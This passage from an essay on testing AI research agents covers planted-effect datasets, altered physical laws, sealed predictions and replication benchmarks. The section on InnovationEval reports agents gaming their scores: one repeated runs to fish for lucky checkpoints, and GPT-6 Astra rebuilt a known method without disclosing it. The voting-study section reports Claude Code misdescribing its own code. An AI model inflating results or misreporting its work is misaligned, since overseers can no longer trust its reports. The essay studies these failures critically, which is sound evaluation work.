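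| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so reading the papers alone barely helped the auditor. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. At those rates, if one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also had reviewers inspect agents' files, and it warns against trusting an automated reviewer alone.

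Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for AI-generated research. Because logs can miss earlier sessions, authors also need to commit in advance to a list of comparisons.

### A reporting standard

The following rules would let a reader see how many comparisons lie behind a match rate:

1. Before running the agent, list every eligible study, along with the search and the criteria used to find them. Put any quality requirements in the criteria, so that nobody can later reject a study for disagreeing.
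2. For each study, fix the outcome, the subgroup, the tolerance, the number of runs and the way to combine them.
3. Compare the agent's results with every study on the list. If that would cost too much, draw a random sample from the list.
4. Count crashes, missing answers and discarded runs as failures. If something outside the agent's control caused a failure, such as a corrupted file, give a second rate without it.
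5. Publish every mismatch with both results and, if known, the cause.
6. Release the logs and code, and name the run that produced each reported number.

Naming the run matters because a number can be real but describe something other than what the paper claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check. In a sample of papers they examined by hand, about four in five unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers.

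In this invented example, a company announces that its agent matched 9 of 10 published studies, but a list made in advance would have contained 24. The table also includes the 14 missing studies, none of which the agent matched.

| Group of studies | Studies | Matches | Running total | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the company | 10 | 9 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Eligible but not cited | 5 | 0 | 9 of 15 | 60% |
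| Dropped because the main outcome disagreed | 3 | 0 | 9 of 18 | 50% |
| Left out because the agent crashed or gave no answer | 4 | 0 | 9 of 22 | 41% |
| Left out because the runs gave conflicting answers | 2 | 0 | 9 of 24 | 38% |

Counting all 24 comparisons reverses the conclusion. A sound analysis that matched each study 90% of the time would be expected to match about 22 of them, but the agent matched 9. An unsound analysis with a 30% chance of matching each study would match at least 9 about 27% of the time. If the company had also loosened its tolerance after seeing the results, and two of the nine matches depended on that, the agent would have matched only 7 of 24, or 29%.

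Readers often can't get the full list of comparisons, but they can calculate how many unreported mismatches would lower the agreement rate to the baseline. If 9 of 10 reported comparisons match and the baseline is 30%, it would take 20 unreported mismatches, since 9 of 30 is 30%. The agents in FIRE-Bench cost at most 84 cents per task on average, and at that price 20 comparisons would cost less than $17.

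## Testing on data whose right answer is known

A published result can be wrong, familiar to the model, or chosen because it matches the model's analysis. A tester can avoid these problems by creating or altering the data so that the tester knows the right answer before the analysis begins. The table shows four ways to do this with the records from the neonatal example, in which 200 of 384 newborns received the treatment.

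| Type of dataset | How to make it | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted effect | Assign half the newborns at random to an imaginary policy, then change 19 of the treated ones in that half to untreated | The policy cut the treatment by about 10 points |
| No effect | Assign half the newborns at random to an imaginary policy and change nothing else | The policy had no effect |
| Effect removed | Shuffle the real "before" and "after" labels | The data no longer show the published cut |
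| Effect reversed | Swap the real "before" and "after" labels | The data show a rise of 20 points |

The datasets with an imaginary policy don't require a published finding. When the tester removes or reverses a real effect, the data contradict the published study, so an agent that repeats the study's conclusion will be wrong.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) adds a column for an imaginary randomised programme to a real study's data. It also plants effects on employment in 200 simulated trials, with d = 0.127 in half of them and d = 0.190 in the other half. A test specified in advance should detect the smaller effect about 80% of the time and the larger one about 99% of the time.

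Those detection rates limit what any analyst can score. Suppose a test contains 50 datasets with a planted effect, which a good analysis detects 80% of the time, and 50 with no effect, where it raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A good analyst will get about 40 of the first group and 47 or 48 of the second right, so the best score anyone can expect is about 88 out of 100. Always answering "effect" would score 50.

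### Why agreement with the literature picks the wrong analyst

Suppose a tester takes 100 published datasets, each with a finding in one of two directions, and reverses the effect in 50 of them. One analyst always gives the published answer from memory. Another follows the data and is right 90% of the time.

| Measure | Relies on recall | Follows the data |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 50 original datasets | 50 | 45 |
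| Right on the 50 reversed datasets | 0 | 45 |
| Right on all 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Agrees with the literature on all 100 | 100 | 50 |

An ordinary comparison with published studies uses only original datasets, so the analyst who relies on recall would rank first, by 50 to 45. Counting agreement on all 100 datasets would be even more misleading, because the analyst who follows the data agrees with the literature on only 50, and five of those agreements are mistakes on reversed datasets.

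Most agents probably fall between these extremes. If an agent answers from memory on a share q of the datasets and follows the data with accuracy a on the rest, then

Score on original data = q + (1 − q)a

Score on reversed data = (1 − q)a

The difference between the two scores is q. An agent that scores 93% on original data and 63% on reversed data is answering from memory about 30% of the time, and its accuracy when it follows the data is 0.63 / 0.70, or 90%. With only 50 datasets of each kind, the estimate of q has a standard error of about 8 points. The estimate also assumes that the agent uses its memory equally often on original and reversed data, although a conflict between its memory and the data might make it more careful.

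### What agents do when the data contradict them

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ran a test of this kind on current models. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies of gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the published answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different option. They also made a third version, in which they only reordered and renamed things, to check that editing the files did not change the answers. They calculated a simple statistic on every file to confirm which answer the file supported.

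One question is which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The published answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". They also swapped PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7. The answer changed to PAX7 in only 5 of 16 runs.

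The table's last column gives the share of runs in which the agent was right on the original data, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

| Model | Right on original data | Right without any data | Followed reversed data | Passed all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
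| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% on the original data and 61% on the reversed data, so by the formula above, 34% of answers came from memory. This is close to the 30% of reversed runs in which the agents kept the published answer. Haiku, the least accurate on the original data, did best in the last column. But part of its lead came from runs in which it switched answers after the evidence disappeared, without reporting that any was missing, and the sample is too small to conclude that weaker models follow data better.

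The agents could usually do the analysis. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about chance level, while their accuracy with data barely changed. They followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so familiar gene names had probably been biasing them towards the published answer.

An AI judge that has the published answer may not notice when a run ignores the data. When Zhang and Li compared a run that followed the reversed data with one that ignored them, the standard judge preferred the run that followed the data only about 12% of the time. Telling judges that matching the published answer was not enough raised this rate to between 73% and 83%.

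Models do not always stick to what they already know. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models inferred more from new results than a rational agent would. Those models made a series of choices as results came in, and their prior knowledge may have been vaguer than a textbook fact about PECAM1. A tester should therefore measure how the agent weighs new results against prior knowledge on the kind of task it will do.

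### Whether agents find effects in noise

An agent can respond to data and still report effects that aren't there. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2-Codex on eleven datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, it gave 100 answers on the real data and 100 on a copy with every column shuffled separately, which destroyed any relationship between the columns. The tests also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names or an opening statement that the answer was surely yes.

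A positive conclusion passed if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the answers on real and shuffled data overlapped by less than 20%. Five datasets met both conditions. On five others, the agent leaned towards no, which may well be correct.

The remaining dataset, about student–teacher ratios in schools, shows why the shuffled copy is useful. The agent's average answer was 55.8, slightly more positive than the 53.5 it gave to a question about mortgage lending. But its answers on real and shuffled data overlapped by 28% for the schools, compared with 10% for the mortgages, so someone who looked only at the real data would have put more trust in the less reliable conclusion.

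The agent sometimes answered with a strong yes on shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues found that in these runs it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

They also planted signals of known strength. They fitted a regression to each real dataset, took its predictions as the signal, and added random noise:

Noise variance = signal variance × (1 − s) / s

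Here s is the share of the variance that the signal explains. At s = 0.01 the noise has 99 times the variance of the signal, and at s = 0.1 it has 9 times. The agent's answers became more positive as s rose, except on two datasets where the planted effect was in the opposite direction to the one in the question. On those two, the answers correctly became more negative.

### Random controls for three Kosmos hypotheses

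Random controls can also test a claim that an agent has already made. Nusrat and Nusrat used them this way to audit Kosmos's radiation research. The empirical p-value in the table is the share of random genes or gene sets that did at least as well as the ones Kosmos named.

| Claim | Sample | Result | Random controls | Empirical p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond to radiation more strongly through the p53 protein | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 10,000 sets of 5 genes | 0.756 |
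| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 10,000 single genes | 0.341 |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 10,000 single genes | 0.0039 |
| A 12-gene score ranks patients by how soon prostate cancer returns | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 5,000 sets of 12 genes | 0.0166 |
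| Patients with a higher score have a much higher rate of recurrence | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 5,000 sets of 12 genes | 0.3738 |

Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis about OGT and CDO1 as well supported, the 12-gene score as uncertain and the p53 hypothesis as false.

The verdict on p53 is too strong. The correlation did point the wrong way, but four cell lines are too few to settle the question. They have only 24 possible rank orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, almost exactly the share that the random gene sets produced. Even a perfect correlation would arise by chance 8% of the time (2 of the 24 orders), so the hypothesis had almost no chance of passing at the usual 5% level.

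The conclusion about the 12-gene score depends heavily on the choice of control. The score's hazard ratio is the factor by which the recurrence rate changes with each one-unit increase in the score. It differed significantly from 1 in a standard test (p = 0.007), so the score predicts recurrence. But more than a third of the random gene sets had an effect at least as large. The activity of many genes rises and falls with cell growth, so a random set can predict recurrence too, and the 12 genes may have no special role.

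With five comparisons, a strict correction lowers the threshold for the p-value from 0.05 to 0.01, and only CDO1 passes.

### ARIA's invented worlds

A tester can also invent a world and let the agent experiment in it. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a benchmark from ARIA, a British research funding agency. It has five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each follows about five rules that differ from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

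An agent called Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses, another decides which to test, and a third runs the experiment. This continues until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass. Gemini and GPT models then vote on how many of the rules Albert has found, and people have checked many of the results.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
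|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | All five | Two |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most three in each | At most three in each |

If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. The report dates from June 2026, and newer models have since replaced both. The results still show that models could discover unfamiliar rules by experiment, at least in simple worlds.

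Two scoring choices make the results look better than those of a typical run. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run. It also does not penalize false rules, so a theory with three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one with only the three true rules, as Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge.

In a second ARIA test, agents try to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients for a material. The measurements contain random noise, but the final score depends on the material's true quality, so a lucky reading doesn't raise it. Letting Albert write code or keep notes between runs improved the results surprisingly little.

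### Known laws with altered formulas

Other tests change a real law slightly, so that a remembered formula gives the wrong answer. In *NewtonBench*, for example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. An agent that doubles the distance and sees the force fall to an eighth can work out that the exponent is 3, but one that relies on memory will answer 2.

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones. They placed each altered law in three settings, ranging from the law alone to a complex system in which other equations obscure it, which made 324 tasks. The agent chooses its own experiments and passes if its formula has the right form, even if its constants are wrong. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three newer models.

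| Model | Test published | All tasks | Hardest laws in complex systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 72.9% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 65.0% | 13.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | November 2026 | 66.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | November 2026 | 46.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | November 2026 | 37.7% | 7.4% |

The 2025 scores are historical, and the 2026 ones come from lighter models in a somewhat different set-up, so the table does not show what the strongest current models can do. Yu, Feng and colleagues also looked at why runs went wrong. In 25.1% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent made claims its own data did not support, and in 15.7% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. A tool that made the agent record the evidence for and against each hypothesis lowered these rates to 19.8% and 9.5% and raised the overall score from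 46.6% to 60.9%.

*SciGame* includes a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, paired each original law with an altered version. In one setting the agent receives both formulas and has to identify the right one, and in the other it has to find the formula itself. These are GPT-6 Astra's success rates with four observations, when only an exact formula counts:

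| Task | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a classic law from two formulas | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| Find the formula of a classic law | 66.7% | 0% |
| Identify a law from a 2026 paper from two formulas | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| Find the formula of a law from a 2026 paper | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws make it harder for models to accept altered ones. The identification tasks suggest this is only part of the explanation, because GPT-6 Astra recognised altered laws about as often as original ones when it had both formulas, so it did not favour the familiar law. An altered formula is also harder to find, and four observations may be too few to determine it. With eight observations and a looser standard that required only accurate predictions, the model succeeded on 65.3% of the altered laws from 2026 papers.

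Some simulated worlds do not test whether an agent relies on memory. According to Zhao and colleagues, the older benchmarks DiscoveryWorld (2024) and BoxingGym (2025) both let agents choose experiments, and both score the agents' numerical predictions, but neither includes altered versions of known laws. BoxingGym also takes tasks from published work, so some of the answers might be in a model's training data. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) builds on BoxingGym and scores forecasts for experiments that the agent has not seen.

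### Objections to artificial data

Artificial data can be too clean, because a simulator may leave out the missing values, faulty measurements and variables that influence one another in real datasets. *SciGame* has no measurement noise. When Zheng and colleagues added a tiny amount of noise to *NewtonBench*, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 13–15%. A high score on clean data may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system would analyze hospital records.

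The best answer is to plant the effect in real data, which statisticians call the plasmode approach. The neonatal example does this with an imaginary policy, keeping the real birth weights and missing values in the file. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) applies the approach to answers that language models gave while playing people with different traits. It splits each answer into the part that the separate traits predict and a remainder, then gives each remainder a random sign. This keeps realistic noise but removes interactions, which are extra effects of particular combinations of traits. The benchmark then plants interactions in chosen places and checks whether a method finds them. *SleuthBench* (2026) similarly plants patterns in tables, including data-quality problems that an analyst should notice.

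An agent might also detect how the testers altered the data instead of analysing the data. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap from an old file name hidden in a compressed file, and Albert sometimes looked through the logs of earlier runs. The data can also reveal the alteration. For example, if a tester shuffles every column separately, some children may appear to have university degrees. Shuffling only the outcome removes the effect being tested and leaves the relationships among the other columns intact.

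Zhang and Li dealt with hidden traces by writing every file, including the originals, with the same program. It also helps to include unaltered cases so that an agent can't score well by assuming everything is reversed. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), for example, has one scene with ordinary physics and 14 that each change one law. A tester can also ask a separate model to pick out the altered files without doing the analysis, and rework the files if that model does better than chance.

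When AI models help to build a test, what they invent may be easy for similar models to guess. The web version of ARIA's report raises this possibility and leaves it open. Having people design some of the worlds and comparing scores on those with scores on the others would help to measure the effect.

The most serious objection to these tests is that they can penalise good judgement. If a file suggests that PAX7 marks endothelial cells, a biologist should suspect the file. Suppose the chance of swapped labels is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that the textbooks are wrong about PECAM1 is 1 in a million. If both would produce the same data, swapped labels are 1,000 times as likely. An agent that kept PECAM1 for this sound reason would still fail on Zhang and Li's measure.

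This explains only some of their results. In most runs that kept the published answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict. They followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary 67% of the time, only slightly more than the 61% for reversals in general. Also, some surprising patterns are real. *SleuthBench* cites a study in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, probably because doctors sent them to intensive care sooner. An analyst who assumed the labels were wrong would have missed this.

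A fairer test would have the agent report what the data show and, separately, what it concludes is true and why. An agent could then get full marks for answering that PAX7 has the endothelial pattern in this file but that someone has probably swapped the labels. Testers can also vary how much background the agent receives, as Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) do in *PhysGym*, a set of simulated physics problems. Comparing scores with and without the background shows whether the background helps the agent interpret the data or leads the agent to ignore them.

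## Testing on results the model cannot have seen

Tests with planted effects or invented worlds have known answers, but their data can differ from the data scientists work with. A tester can use real data and still rule out recall by choosing a question whose answer is unpublished or not yet measured. The agent commits to an answer before the tester compares it with the reference result. The claims that Kosmos and Co-Scientist matched unpublished work rest on the same idea.

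### How to seal a prediction

1. Write down the question, the outcome, the population and the matching rule.
2. Give the agent the data and a neutral question. Ask for an estimate, a 95% interval and the code.
3. Seal the files by depositing them with a third party or publishing their checksum. Anyone can compute the checksums of a few hundred likely answers, so add a line of random characters to a short file before sealing it.
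4. Get the reference result from people who have not seen the agent's answer.
5. Open both, apply the rule and report the outcome, whatever it is.

The rule should allow for uncertainty in both results:

z = (prediction − reference result) / √(SE² of prediction + SE² of reference result)

Suppose the agent predicts that a second hospital's new policy will cut use of a treatment by 13 points, with a standard error of 4. The hospital later measures a cut of 20 points, with a standard error of 5. The gap is 7 points, the combined standard error is 6.4, and z is about 1.1, so the prediction and the measurement are compatible.

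A simpler rule is to check whether the prediction falls inside the reference's 95% interval. This is stricter than it looks, because even if both results are unbiased and equally precise, the prediction will miss the interval 17% of the time.

With enough questions, a tester can also check the agent's stated uncertainty. About 95% of the z values should lie between −1.96 and 1.96. If many more than 5% fall outside that range, the agent is overconfident or the true effects differ between settings. An agent can score well on this check by giving very wide intervals, so the tester should also compare its errors with those of a simple forecast, such as the average of earlier hospitals' results.

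### What to withhold

Even if a paper's result is hidden from the model, the title can reveal the finding. For example, a 2020 paper by Thompson and colleagues is titled *Universal vote-by-mail has no impact on partisan turnout or vote share*.

The task also needs a neutral question. Even a neutral question is a clue if it asks about one unusual outcome out of fifty, because people tend to ask about outcomes where they found something. Mixing in outcomes with no effect removes that clue.

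Related drafts are harder to find. Conference abstracts, grant applications, theses and the team's earlier papers may contain part of the answer, as the 2023 phage paper did for Co-Scientist. Comments in the code, the names of data files, or the researchers' own conversations with the model may also contain part of it.

Evaluators need to block agents' internet access when the answer is already online. Owen and Bye did this because the reference paper was public. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) could leave the web open because their reference papers were not yet online.

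### An old voting study with new elections

The vote-by-mail paper later became a test of how an agent handles new data. Andy Hall, one of its authors, had Claude Code reproduce it and extend it from 2018 to 2024, which took less than an hour. Graham Straus then rebuilt the extension by hand. Straus and Hall (2026) compare the two versions in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*

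The original study used counties in California, Utah and Washington that began mailing every voter a ballot at different times. It compared changes in those counties with changes in other counties in the same state. Its most flexible version also allowed each county to follow its own curved trend.

On the old data, Claude Code matched every published estimate exactly. It had the authors' data and code, so this shows little more than that it could translate and run them. The new data required it to find and clean information itself:

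| Part of the extension | Claude Code's result |
|---|---|
| When California counties adopted the new voting system | 29 of 30 right |
| Vote shares and turnout for elections that both collected | Correlations with Straus's data above 0.999 |
| County-level election results collected | 349 of the 611 that Straus collected (57%) |

The 57% follows from the county counts that Straus and Hall list for each race. Claude Code missed 204 results from races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, and 58 from California's 2021 recall election, which Straus had chosen to include. Comparing only the elections in both datasets would have shown almost perfect accuracy and left out these missing results.

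The omission barely changed the estimates, because every county in Utah and Washington was already mailing ballots to all voters by then. The table shows three of the estimated effects, with 0.01 equal to one percentage point.

| Effect of mailing ballots to all voters | Original, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | Straus, same definition | Straus, other definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share, with curved trends | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
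| Turnout, with curved trends | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Turnout, without trends | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

The last column shows a more serious problem than the missing races. Claude Code counted a California county as treated once it adopted the Voter's Choice Act, which was the right rule until 2018. But in 2020 California began mailing ballots to all voters, whether or not their county had adopted the act. If treatment means that every voter gets a ballot by mail, all California counties count as treated from 2020, and the effect on vote share rises from 0.004 to 0.009. Claude Code's 0.003 looks accurate next to 0.004 only because both analyses used the older definition. According to the Niskanen Center's *can ai vibe research replace social science*, Hall has since built a tool that lets readers change design choices and see how the results change.

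Straus and Hall found the worst errors where Claude Code went beyond the original analysis:

- It skipped a comparison of the effects before and after 2018 that the prompt had asked for.
- It calculated no turnout figures for 2022, although it had the numbers it needed.
- It tested the results without the 2024 election when the prompt had suggested leaving out 2020.
- It wrote that one analysis covered only counties that eventually adopted the act, but its code included others.
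- It kept poor records of how it had collected the data.

When Straus ran the skipped comparison with curved trends, the effect on Democratic vote share was 0.9 points up to 2018 and about −1.0 points afterwards. This change is not visible in the average effect of 0.3 points.

This was an audit, which is weaker than a sealed test. Straus and Hall don't say whether Straus finished his dataset before looking at Claude Code's, and Hall was judging an extension of his own paper. Straus also made mistakes. He first gave Imperial County the same adoption date as Claude Code, and the datasets would have agreed on the wrong date if he had not found a press release about the county's vote.

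### Replications with both outcomes

One paper cannot show how often an agent reaches the right verdict on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) used 39 social-science claims that human teams in the SCORE programme had tested on new data. The replications met their success criteria for 20 claims and failed them for 19, so an agent that always answered "replicated" would be right only 51% of the time, whereas it would get a perfect score on a benchmark where every claim held up.

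The agent extracts the details of the original study and searches the web for suitable new data. It then plans the replication, runs it, and interprets the output. A language model graded most of the steps from 0 to 100.

| Step | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details of the study | 57.6 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
| Finding at least one of the right data sources | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
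| Finding all of them | 10.5% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Planning | 77.5 | 69.2 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Running the analysis | 80.5 | 69.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Interpreting the output | 82.3 | 87.0 | 94.5 | 91.3 |
| Reaching the human team's verdict | 61.5% | 48.7% | 66.7% | 76.9% |

These models are old, so the pattern matters more than the scores. o3 and GPT-5 ran the analyses equally well, but GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 30 claims and o3 on 26. The difference may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for GPT-5's rate runs from about 62% to 87%. Both models scored much lower on agreement than on running the code. Translating the original programs into Python helped agents complete a run, but translation errors sometimes changed the numbers.

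The models did worst at finding data. Even the best one found every required source for only 3 of the 19 studies whose data were online. Failed searches did not affect the later steps, because Nguyen and colleagues then supplied the human team's data and, in the main test, its code. An agent that reruns a human team's code on the same data is reproducing the team's replication, which is much easier than carrying one out. When GPT-5 had the data without the code, its plans improved but it agreed less often with the human verdicts.

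### Reinventing a recent training method

In Owen and Bye's test, InnovationEval, an agent must invent a way of training language models that works as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have seen it in training. Each model received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat.

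The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieves:

Share of gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. If the baseline were 60 and SDPO scored 70, that would be a score of 61.5. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

GPT-5.6 Sol's share is 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the share is 15% when results are compared after similar training times. The model also seems to have copied methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5 described the repeated runs that inflated its results as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

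Before Owen and Bye finished writing up the study, new models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the technique in its write-up, although it had searched the code it was given for the word "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several poor results.

Even the models that knew the technique did not match the published gain, and neither did Claude Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Carrying out the idea was therefore also difficult, so the low scores of the models without the paper cannot be due entirely to a lack of ideas. To isolate the ability to invent, one could compare the same agent's scores with and without the paper.

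The only reference technique here is an unusually successful one. Most human attempts to improve training also fail, and the failed attempts don't become reference papers.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so no model could have looked them up. One question was about how to describe and control the personas of language models. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resemble the examples it relies on.

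Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

| Criterion | Personas | Detecting changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
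| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples and dropped them too soon. In the second project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal was possible.

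More time would probably not have helped, since both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. The model found a real dataset that had changed over time, which Claude had mostly worked without, but it made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

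The logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. Owen and Bye's agents, by contrast, inflated their scores. The difference may be due to the tasks, because repeating runs can produce a lucky score but is less useful for persuading a reviewer.

In a shadow evaluation, a fair reviewer can accept a different answer if the agent reached it by a sound method. But these reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They also didn't score a human-written paper on the same question, so the scores have no baseline. A better design would give reviewers the agent's paper and one from a second human team with the same time and budget, without telling them who wrote which.

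Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues recorded predictions from twelve of their co-authors. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected errors that the agents could not resolve, and they were wrong. Without that record, the team could easily have decided afterwards that the engineering had been easy.

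### Medicine's predictions for unfinished trials

Medical researchers were testing sealed predictions before AI agents existed. Insurance records show which drugs patients took and what happened to them, but doctors give different drugs to different kinds of patients, which can make a drug look better or worse than it is. Randomised trials avoid this by assigning drugs at random. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) tested whether careful analyses of insurance records reach the same answers as trials.

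Their project, RCT-DUPLICATE, imitated 32 trials. For each one, the team wrote a protocol, checked that enough patients were available and registered the protocol publicly. Only then did it compare outcomes between the drugs, after matching patients on more than 100 characteristics. It had also fixed three rules for agreement in advance:

| Rule | All 32 trials | The 16 closest imitations | The other 16 |
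|---|---|---|---|
| Both results fall on the same side of "no effect" | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| The database estimate is inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| z is between −1.96 and 1.96 | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The team decided what counted as a close imitation only after the main analysis, so the difference between the last two columns is weaker evidence than the overall rates.

The published results also provide a baseline. Without matching on patient characteristics, the database estimate would have fallen inside the trial's interval in about 13 of the 32 cases (41%), compared with 21 (66%) with matching. Reporting only the 66% would credit the matching with many agreements that would have occurred without it.

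Thirty of the trials already had published results. In Harvard Gazette's *real world answers for patients running out of time* (2026), Shirley Wang acknowledges the criticism that analysts who know a trial's result may tailor their work to match it. Registering a protocol does not fully answer this criticism, because analysts can already know the result when they write it. The team therefore decided to predict the results of seven trials that were still running, as reported by RAPS (2019), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

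*U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, 2026) gives the outcomes so far. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the treatments.

| Trial | Field | Trial result (95% interval) | Prediction | Prediction without adjustment | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.7 |
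| GRADE | Diabetes | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) | 1.01 | 0.97 | −2.6 |
| SEPRA | Diabetes | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) | 1.30 | 1.49 | −0.8 |
| SOUL | Diabetes | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | 1.35 | 1.70 | −0.1 |
| COBRRA-VTE | Blood clots | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) | 0.67 | 0.79 | −2.1 |
| COBRRA-AF | Irregular heartbeat | Not finished | 0.69 | 0.75 | – |

Four of the six finished trials agree with the prediction by the z rule. SOUL is the most impressive match, because the unadjusted estimate was far off and the adjusted one was almost exactly right. PRONOUNCE is the least impressive, because it stopped early and its interval is so wide that any prediction from 0.59 to 2.79 would have fallen inside it. COBRRA-VTE counts as a mismatch, although the trial and the prediction favoured the same drug.

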